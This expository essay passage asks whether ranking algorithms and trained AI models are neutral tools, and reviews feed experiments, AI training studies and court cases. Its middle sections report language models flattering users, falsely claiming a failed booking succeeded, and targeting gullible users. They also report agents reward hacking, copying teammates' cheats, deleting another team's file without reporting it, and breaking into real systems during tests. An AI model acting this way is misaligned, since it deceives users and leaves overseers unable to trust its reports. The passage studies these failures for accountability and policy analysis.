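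The new opinions fit what the ranked feed contained. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in it than in the same person's chronological feed, while liberal posts were 3% more common. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds. Posts from political activists were 27% more common in the ranked feed, and posts from news organizations were 58% less common. The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

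### Why switching back does so little

Removing a ranked feed doesn't reverse its effect on people's opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people keep following the accounts that the algorithm introduced them to. Participants who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

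An invented example shows how this makes the two experiments come out differently. Suppose a woman follows 40 accounts that each post once a day. Two belong to conservative activists, so activists supply 5% of her chronological feed. She switches to the ranked feed, where activists supply 25% of the posts, and follows eight more of them. If she then switches back, ten of the 48 accounts in her chronological feed belong to activists, or about 21%. Switching the algorithm on raised the activists' share of her feed by 20 percentage points, but switching it off lowers their share by only about four.

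This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes. Their volunteers had already had plenty of time to follow accounts that Facebook and Instagram recommended, and a chronological feed kept showing them posts from those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues note that there have been political effects when people left a platform completely and so stopped seeing the accounts they followed. In a 2018 experiment, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. The null result on Facebook is therefore good evidence that switching to a chronological feed does little to reverse any effects of ranking, but weak evidence that ranking never had any.

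The explanation also complicates Clegg's picture of the user as a shopper. People on X chose whom to follow, but the ranked feed had affected which accounts they came across.

The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the two groups of users, because the experiment randomized who switched feeds but not which feed people had used before. Those on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they can't rule out differences in personality. Some people on the chronological feed had probably also used the ranked feed before, since Twitter introduced it in 2016.

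The experiment comes closer than any audit to showing the effect Stuart Russell describes, because a real recommender changed real people's opinions and which accounts they followed. It doesn't show that these changes helped the system meet its objective. For that, researchers would have to find that people with the new opinions clicked more or became easier to predict, and that the ranking had learned to exploit this. A system that optimizes only for the next click could have changed opinions in the same way by accident.

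### Moving the hostile posts

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's feed as a whole, while Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed one part of it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. In the summer of 2024, they used a language model to check political posts on X for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and to flag any post with at least four. About 11% of the posts people saw before the intervention met that threshold.

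Two parallel experiments were completed by 1,256 people in total. After three days with unchanged feeds, some people in one experiment spent a week with flagged posts moved far down, while some in the other spent the week with extra flagged posts. Each experiment also had a comparison group whose feeds stayed the same.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to flagged posts | −91% | +23% |
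| Warmth toward the other party afterwards, in degrees from 0 to 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed, from 0 to 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to the rise in American partisan hostility over about three years, but the margins of error are wide. The true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The changes in anger no longer showed up in a survey after the experiment. Still, the two experiments moved people in opposite directions, as one would expect if the posts were responsible, and about three-quarters of the participants hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

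This is consistent with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that X's ranking doesn't change affective polarization. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the posts most likely to cause hostility, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes the mix of posts in many ways, and some of those changes may cancel each other out.

Removing the hostile posts had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. In an exploratory analysis, hostile posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, but political posts drew more than posts on other topics. A system that maximizes engagement could therefore fill a feed with hostile posts just by showing more political ones, without anyone at the company choosing that result.

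Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The 9,386 participants either kept the platforms' own rankings or got one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted compassionate posts or one that added reliable news.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by about 1.5 degrees. The effect on the researchers' broader index of polarization was tiny, at 0.027 standard deviations. The alternatives did not significantly change people's well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still got the usual feeds on their phones. If a platform made such a change for everyone,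 people might also change what they post, which an experiment on a few thousand readers can't measure.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings. The ranking that added news was among the best at reducing polarization, but its users reported clearly worse experiences than people who kept the platforms' own rankings. Stray and colleagues suspect that people may have found the added news unpleasant, or missed the posts it pushed out. Another ranking, which promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, reduced polarization about as much without making people's experiences significantly worse.

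The alternative rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit by an average of 22 and 12 seconds a day, but increased it on X by about 19 seconds. If companies had already found the ranking that keeps people online longest, we might expect every alternative to reduce time on the platform. The increase on X is small, but it counts against the claim that X has to be divisive to hold people's attention.

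### Half an hour on an imitation YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a copy of YouTube built for the study. In three of them, participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from lists of four recommendations. Some people got lists in which three of the four videos took the same side as the last one, while others got two from each side. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole effect directly by showing some people increasingly extreme videos and others videos that stayed at the same level.

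The slanted lists affected what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. Liu and colleagues had made these lists more one-sided than YouTube's own, so the result is evidence against the idea that a few partisan recommendations can radicalize a typical viewer. The video the researchers picked to start a session did have some effect on moderates' opinions, which suggests that the surveys could detect a change of opinion.

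Each session in Liu and colleagues' study lasted 15 to 30 minutes, while Gauthier and colleagues' participants had seven weeks to discover and follow new accounts. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of longer exposure, or effects on a small number of susceptible people. They also can't tell whether YouTube's recommendations were more harmful before the company changed them in 2019.

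### Did anyone choose the tilt?

X's tilt toward conservative posts is a good test of whether an operator chose an outcome, because its owner, Elon Musk, is unusually easy to suspect of choosing it. Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, about a year after Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, but they cite an earlier study that found a similar tilt long before he bought the company.

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) is by Twitter researchers and outside academics. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen group, which included nearly two million daily users, on a chronological one. The researchers used this group to measure how much further ranking spread politicians' tweets. In six of the seven countries they studied, ranking helped the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In the United States it also favored right-leaning news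 sources.

The tilt appeared in six countries under different management, so it probably didn't depend on Musk's politics. More likely, the system had learned to promote certain kinds of posts because they draw engagement, and the right was posting more of them.

But it doesn't settle whether anybody chose the tilt that Gauthier and colleagues found in 2023. Musk's engineers could have added a preference of their own to a system that already leaned that way. The two studies also measured different things, so comparing their results can't show whether the tilt grew. Twitter had published the earlier finding in 2021, so anyone who ran the system after that, including Musk, could have known about the tilt and corrected it. That makes it hard to call leaving the tilt in place an accident, even if it wasn't a political decision.

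Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, looked for the cause in data that Milli and colleagues collected in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained more from the ranking than others did, whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. In a politically balanced group of 376 participants, Musk's own account appeared in 94 people's chronological feeds and 179 people's ranked feeds.

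Accounts also tended to gain if they posted agitating content or if Musk had replied to them or reposted them. Once the researchers controlled for these factors and for whether Twitter had verified the account, the advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared. This fits a ranking that promotes agitating content and accounts Musk interacts with, and has no rule about politics. In Phillips-Brown's terms, such a ranking could be neutral between parties, although its users would still get a feed that leaned right.

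The analysis is correlational, so it can't prove that the ranking worked this way. It also doesn't show why Musk's account spread so widely. Someone at the company may have boosted it, or the software may have promoted it because so many people followed it and reacted to it. In the second case, Musk could have skewed the feed without anyone changing the code, just by replying to people he liked, as any user might. People who call technology a neutral tool blame its operators or its users, but Musk was both. To find out which role mattered, we would need internal records like those Haugen took from Facebook.

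### Could networks do this on their own?

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, suspect that critics blame ranking for problems that arise wherever people can follow one another and repost what they like. They built a simulated platform where 500 users could post about the news, repost and follow one another. Each user was a language model playing a person whose age, politics, religion and other traits came from a survey of American voters.

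The simulated users soon sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with an index that runs from −1, when people follow only their own side, to 1, when they follow only the other. The average was −0.84, so about 92% of connections between partisans were within a party. Attention was also very unequal. The most popular 10% of users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and 10% of posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan users were slightly more popular.

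Larooij and Törnberg's model included a simple kind of engagement ranking, so their claim that all this happened without recommendation algorithms isn't quite right. Half of the posts in each feed came from accounts the user didn't follow, and the software favored posts that others had reposted often. Their argument depends on a variant in which the software picked the newest of these posts instead. In that variant, users were as divided by party as before, but attention was much less concentrated, with the most popular user averaging 56 followers, down from 203. So in this model, people's own choices seem to be enough to divide a platform by party, while ranking causes much of the gap in attention between the most popular users and everyone else. Removing the ranking also strengthened the link between being extreme and being popular, which should worry people who see chronological feeds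 as a solution.

It is hard to know how far to trust simulated users. A language model that plays a Republican may follow other Republicans because it has learned that Republicans do so, and real people may be less predictable. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns with two other language models, but those may have learned the same stereotypes. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence. It simulated 13,835 users and compared one of its results with an experiment on people. In both, adding news to the feed had an effect in the same direction and of similar strength relative to the amount of news added. However, this comparison only tests how simulated users react to news, not whom they decide to follow.

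Even if real networks divide themselves this way, that can't explain why opinions changed on X. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned participants to switch to the ranked feed or not, and both groups used the same network. The network may help explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect, since a chronological feed still shows posts from the accounts a person already follows.

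## Whether language models show the same gap

Nobody outside X can retrain its ranking system to maximize something else and observe the effect, but researchers can run this kind of experiment on language models, the programs that write the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some companies let anyone download their models, so a university lab can copy one, train the copy to raise a score the lab chooses, and give the copy and the original the same tasks. If the copy makes more false claims, the training is the likely cause, because the two were identical before it.

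Language model developers write down more of what they want than feed operators do. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how its models should behave. Such documents make it easier to compare the intended objective with the result.

### Thumbs up

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages this behavior, which is usually called sycophancy.

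OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI weights each one, much as X weights likes and replies. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

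A signal can lose influence even if nobody changes it. A higher weight for replies moved post B above post A. Similarly, adding a thumbs-up signal can move a flattering answer above a candid one that does better on the primary signal, even if nobody writes code to favor flattery.

Defenders of the neutral-tool view can fairly reply that people chose the ratings and had a warning. OpenAI's automated tests looked good and users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy but did not test for it before release. OpenAI launched the update anyway, which it later called "the wrong call." Three days after completing the rollout, it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Marc Andreessen's claim that people control AI holds up well in this case.

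The people in control at OpenAI had good intentions and had put them in writing. A test for flattery would have helped more than better intentions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That aim is sensible, but long-term satisfaction is hard to measure, as Arvind Narayanan pointed out about feeds.

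### Two users in a hundred

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it what user ratings do by themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model only on user ratings. They started with a version of Meta's Llama that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Over several rounds of training, other language models played the users and rated its answers.

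| Setting | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encourage it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks about politics | Agree, however extreme the user's view |

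These behaviors appeared within a few rounds. But in the first setting, the researchers had unrealistically assumed that every user would reward encouragement. They therefore divided the users into a "gameable" group, whose background notes hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and an independent group that preferred good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and give the others proper advice.

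A hypothetical example shows why training would produce this. Among 1,000 users, 20 are gameable. Good advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of the independent users and 30% of the gameable ones, while encouragement gets one from 20% and 90%. Giving everybody good advice gets 790 thumbs-up, and encouraging everybody gets 214. Giving good advice to the independent users and encouragement to the gameable ones gets 802. That is only 12 more than good advice for everybody, but training still favors it. The harm is also easy to miss, because someone who read 50 of these conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

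Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation.

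A defender of neutrality can say that the researchers chose to train on ratings and invented the users who reward bad advice. Using invented users limits what the experiment can tell us about real people, though only a few of them need to resemble the gameable users for the same problem to arise. The point about choosing ratings applies more strongly to a company that trains on them now than it did before the experiment. Williams and colleagues published their results about five months before the GPT-4o update, so it is harder to call the update's flattery unforeseeable.

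The reply doesn't cover how the victims were chosen, though. A con man picks people who look gullible, but no person picked the 2% as targets. The researchers included them in the population, and the model learned in training how to treat them differently.

### Winning customers and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches based on real product descriptions, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. Twenty simulated readers compared two versions of each text, and the training reinforced the one most of them preferred. In the method shown in the table, the models also learned to predict the readers' comments. Another language model then checked the texts for problems.

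| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
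| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou describe the fifth row as a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which is correct but sounds worse than a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Some of the false claims were small. One pitch for a watch case said it was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and a post about a bombing changed "at least 78" deaths to 80. The models made these claims even though they had been instructed to be truthful.

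El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behavior in the posts, and both increased. But winning and deceiving were less closely linked than the word "bargain" suggests. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's pitches became slightly less honest with hardly any gain in sales. When people compared Llama's sales pitches, they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. So the gain was not limited to simulated readers, although the test doesn't show whether false claims persuaded people.

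This outcome is easy to trace to a human decision. A manager who tells the sales staff to be honest but pays them only by the sale should expect some deception. It is harder to say what a better manager would do, because if deceptive pitches do sell better, an honest company that refuses to train its model on sales will lose customers to a company that does. El and Zou fear that this would start a race to the bottom.

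### The coin at the end of the level

In all these cases, training raised the number that people had asked for. A program can also learn an objective that differs from the specified one. The clearest demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, which used the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

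The researchers then put the coin somewhere else. The program often still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, missing the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the program kept its skill at the game but used it to reach the wrong place.

The reward formula was correct, since the designers wanted the program to get the coin and rewarded it only for that. But in every training level, a program that ran to the end got the same 10 points as one that looked for the coin, so the program couldn't learn the difference from its score. Testing it on a thousand more levels of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the problem.

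Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less common as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to make the program look for them anywhere. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports a method that led a program to the coin in the changed levels without giving it any reward information in those levels.

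The neutral-tool reply works in hindsight, because people chose the training levels and could easily have changed them had they known that the coin's position mattered. Beforehand, though, the designers would have had to guess which coincidence in the training the program would learn. That is manageable in a game with one coin, but a language model learns from far more text than anyone could check for coincidences.

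### Passing the test without doing the job

Companies increasingly use language models as agents that carry out tasks such as writing and running code. Developers often train agents by rewarding them for results that software can check. This makes reward hacking possible, in which an agent gets a good score in a way the designers didn't want, for instance by tampering with the scoring program. The CoinRun program, by contrast, lost points when it missed the coin.

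The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

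| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These are rough estimates. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to dismiss for that reason, and it helps the neutral-tool reply. Rates differ greatly even among models from the same company, presumably because of how it trained them. If training on scores inevitably produced cheating at some fixed rate, these models would cheat about equally often. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models,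 has found that more capable models aren't more likely to cheat. Its researchers think training and alignment techniques are responsible, CyberScoop reports.

The same institute found that every model it tested for this behavior tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, such as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. These were cybersecurity tests, so the rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's. The companies chose the training, and some evidently chose better than others, but they are unlikely to have wanted the cheating it produced, because an agent that fakes its results is a worse product.

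Cheating can also spread among agents without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which arguably invited cheating, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any work to copy.

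After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated, although similar agents rarely did so when working alone. Fewer cheated when an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, but 34% still did. The habit also carried over to new problems where agents had no teammates' work to look at. The cheating rate there was 70% among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% among those that hadn't. A careful operator could therefore test each agent separately, find little wrong, and still end up with a team that cheats.

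### A faulty setup

To test whether a model can hack, developers ask it to break into practice computers and find a hidden piece of information. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems. It later found a fourth. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them.

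This looks like an ideal case for the neutral-tool reply, because people told the software to break into something, gave it false information about where it was, and left the connection open. Anthropic's first explanation similarly described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models seemed to have mistaken real targets for part of the exercise.

After a longer investigation, Anthropic changed its mind, concluding in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to do harm to complete the task. For the most serious incident, researchers reran the model from points partway through, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model's behavior changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. The faulty setup explains how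 the models reached real systems, but not why they carried on despite signs that the systems were real.

It also does not explain a separate incident that the AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers deliberately gave one of the same models internet access, but they did not choose the unauthorized actions it then took online.

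Anthropic also looked for the source of the biased reasoning in its training and found no single cause. The bias appeared in some training runs but didn't become more common as training went on. Williams and colleagues noticed a related effect in 2024, when their models' written reasoning became distorted to justify whatever the training had rewarded. Newer Anthropic models behaved this way less often in a simulated version of the most serious incident, though still at rates the company called concerning, and extra alignment training seemed to help. As with the cheating rates, the makers' choices clearly matter. But "people chose it" is a weak explanation for a behavior if a company with full access to its own training can't identify the choice that caused it.

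In these incidents, as with the Netflix thumbnails, a system pursued the goal it had been given by means that nobody had chosen. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did, so the incidents don't support the idea that software has plans of its own.

They also come close to refuting the claim that every harm traces back to a human choice. The company didn't want the break-ins, and its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. But those tests had never included an exercise with both mixed signals about whether the target was real and no permitted way to succeed, and the instructions in the four incidents didn't specify which systems were off limits. A defender of neutrality can blame people for both omissions, although the first was much harder to see before the incidents.

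## Who answers for an outcome nobody chose

It seems harsh to blame a company for skipping a test that nobody had thought of. Matthias generalizes this intuition in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that we can't fairly blame anyone for some of what learning machines do, because nobody controls the machines closely enough. This would undermine the neutral-tool argument, which depends on there being somebody to blame.

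### An elevator that learns

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts, were free to decide, and had other options. With ordinary machines, the instructions determine who had control. You are responsible if you burn your house down while using a candle properly, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

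Some office towers have elevators that learn by trial and error where people will be waiting. Matthias imagines that one strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and that the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can point out that the elevator has changed its own settings since it left the factory, to suit the traffic in that building. Its engineers may be able to prove that the average wait will eventually be as short as possible, but still be unable to predict what the elevator will do on a particular morning. They can't remove the errors either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

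Matthias thinks we can't realistically give up such machines, and that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they couldn't control. He calls the result a responsibility gap. Feeds seem to create such a gap too. Users supply both the posts and the clicks that the model learns from, and nobody at the company can predict which post will top your feed tomorrow.

But the executive's complaint is about one wait on one day. Matthias mentions in a footnote that engineers can predict such machines' behavior statistically, for example that 97% of elevators will run within 1% of their best performance. He dismisses this because it doesn't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. That is true, but a company with 10,000 such elevators could still expect about 300 to fall short. If falling short meant injuring people, not knowing which elevators would do it would be a poor excuse. Feed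 operators are in the same position, because they rank billions of posts and can measure harm as a rate.

In another footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without proper warning of their dangers, but he calls this a different point. For a feed, it is arguably the main point, since the operator controls whether to run the system and what to tell users about it.

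### Intending, foreseeing and being able to find out

In law, people are negligent if they fail to take reasonable care against a foreseeable kind of harm, even if they lacked the kind of control that Matthias has in mind. A driver who looks at her phone and hits a cyclist didn't choose to hit anyone, and she may have had no control at all by the moment of the crash.

When a feed learns to favor insults because people click on them, for example, we can ask whether its operator intended that outcome, foresaw it, or could have found out about it. The answers change when somebody measures the effect.

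| | Before anyone measures the effect | After analysts report it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company intend it? | No | Probably still no |
| Did the company foresee it? | Only if somebody raised the possibility | Yes, if it leaves the feed as it is |
| Could the company have found out? | Yes, if a reasonable test would have revealed it | It already knows |

The first row hardly changes, which may be why companies like to talk about their intentions. A dentist who knows that drilling will hurt needs a good reason to drill, even though hurting you isn't the aim. Similarly, a company that reads its analysts' report and keeps the same ranking needs a good reason for keeping it.

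Before the measurement, most depends on whether the company could have found out, and how much trouble it should have taken to do so. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a rule for such questions, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor. People should take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a company plans to raise its weight for replies and sees a 5% chance that this will do $40 million worth of harm. *P* × *L* is then $2 million. If a $200,000 trial would reveal the harm in time to prevent it, launching without the trial is negligent, even though the company was 95% sure that nothing would go wrong. Once a trial has revealed the harm, *P* is close to 1, and the company should give up the higher weight unless doing so would cost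 more than $40 million.

The formula excuses a harmful feature if giving it up would be expensive enough, requires somebody to put a price on insults, and relies on a guess for *P* when the failure is of a new kind. It is still useful for a case like Facebook's angry reaction, where users stayed just as active after the company cut the reaction's weight to zero, so *B* turned out to be very small.

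If operators had to answer only for outcomes they knew about, their easiest defense would be to measure nothing. Companies have a reason to try this, since their own research has ended up in front of juries. A duty to monitor removes that incentive by making operators answer for what reasonable monitoring would have shown. The duty has to continue after launch, because retraining can change how a learning system behaves. Drug makers similarly have to keep reporting side effects after a drug is on sale. Monitoring is of little use unless operators must also correct, within a reasonable time, the problems they find.

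These duties close most but not all of Matthias's gap. More tests of the same kind would not have shown that the CoinRun player had never learned to look for the coin. If no reasonable test would have revealed a problem, blaming the operator seems unfair, though somebody may still have to pay for the harm. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law sometimes makes people pay for harm from a risky activity even if they were careful. A company that profits from a system can compensate the people the system hurts without anyone judging its engineers incompetent.

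### "Neutral tools" in American courts

American judges face a version of the neutral-tool question under Section 230. The 1996 law forbids courts to treat a website as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posted there. A website loses this protection for content it helped create, so judges have to decide what counts as helping.

In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in California, drew the line in a case about Roommates.com, which matched people who had a spare room with people who needed one. The site made users choose answers from menus about their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to decide which listings to show them. Fair housing groups sued for discrimination. The court refused to protect the menus or the filtering, because the site had built both around criteria that were allegedly illegal. It did protect the site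 for what people wrote in an open comments box. It explained that a website keeps its protection if it merely provides "neutral tools," such as an ordinary search engine, that people then use for illegal ends. (Roommates.com won in the end, because the court decided in 2012 that the housing law didn't cover the choice of a roommate.)

This is a narrower idea of neutrality than Joseph Pitt's. The judges asked only whether a search engine handles legal and illegal requests the same way, not whether it has values. A tool can be neutral in this sense and still be very good at helping people do harm.

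Judges later applied the idea of neutral tools to recommenders, which suggest things users haven't requested. *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) concerned a man who had joined a heroin group on a social network. The site recommended groups to users and emailed them when somebody answered their posts. He found a dealer through the site and died from the dealer's heroin, which contained fentanyl. The Ninth Circuit held that the recommendations and emails were neutral tools because the site used them for every subject.

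In *Force v. Facebook*, decided the same year by the Second Circuit in New York, victims of Hamas attacks and their families said that Facebook's algorithms had helped Hamas find supporters. The majority replied that publishers have always decided what to show to whom, and that doing it with software makes no difference. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part. In his view, when Facebook suggests a friend or a group, it tells the user that they would like this person or group, and that message comes from Facebook rather than from another user.

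Katzmann seems right that the suggestions are Facebook's own message. But although someone at Facebook chose to send suggestions in general, nobody there chose to introduce a particular person to Hamas, so we can't tell from his argument whether the company was at fault.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Google and Facebook of aiding terrorism. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It observed that the algorithms matched content of any kind with the users most likely to view it. The justices did not decide what Section 230 means. The ruling also helps operators less than it appears to, because aiding terrorism requires conscious participation, and a company that never knowingly helped a terrorist may still have been careless.

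The Third Circuit took a different approach in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's algorithm had shown a ten-year-old girl a video of a "Blackout Challenge," and she died attempting it. Almost two months before the ruling, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court had described compiling a feed as a form of expression by the platform. The Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendation was therefore TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect.

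But the Supreme Court had expressly declined to address feeds that respond only to how users behave online. If an algorithm selected the video because of the girl's past behavior, and nobody at TikTok had an opinion about it, it is odd to call the selection "expression". This route to liability therefore becomes weaker as it becomes clearer that nobody chose the outcome.

In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeals court disagreed with the Third Circuit by three votes to two. Survivors and relatives of the victims of a racist mass shooting in Buffalo argued that addictive feeds had radicalized the gunman. The majority said that Section 230 protects recommendations if they are other people's content, and that the First Amendment protects them if they are the company's own speech. On this view, operators would almost never answer for what they recommend. The dissenters thought the complaint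 was about a product designed to be addictive.

Plaintiffs in the recent trials have relied on this distinction between design and content. It had already worked in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), where the Ninth Circuit let a suit go ahead over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The plaintiffs said that the filter, together with a system of rewards, encouraged dangerous driving. Their claim concerned what Snap had built and didn't depend on anything another user had posted.

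### Two verdicts in two days

On March 24, 2026, a jury in Santa Fe decided that Meta had broken New Mexico's law against unfair business practices. The New Mexico Department of Justice said its case was based on Meta's own conduct, not on content moderation. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jurors found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The judge had told them to count people under 18 in the state who used the platform because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if somebody had. Meta chose what to tell the public about the harm, and this way of counting doesn't require anyone there to have chosen the harm itself.

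A Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube the next day, as Common Dreams reported in *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The jury found the companies negligent in designing their services, in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The $6 million award, reported in Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, is tiny for companies of this size, but thousands of other people have made similar claims. Meta appealed in July, as the Associated Press reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

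### The factory and its pollution

New Mexico also asked the court to make Meta change its platforms. It based this request on public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with rights that everybody shares. Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard this part of the case without a jury and ruled on August 6.

Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions but may not shut it down. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution.

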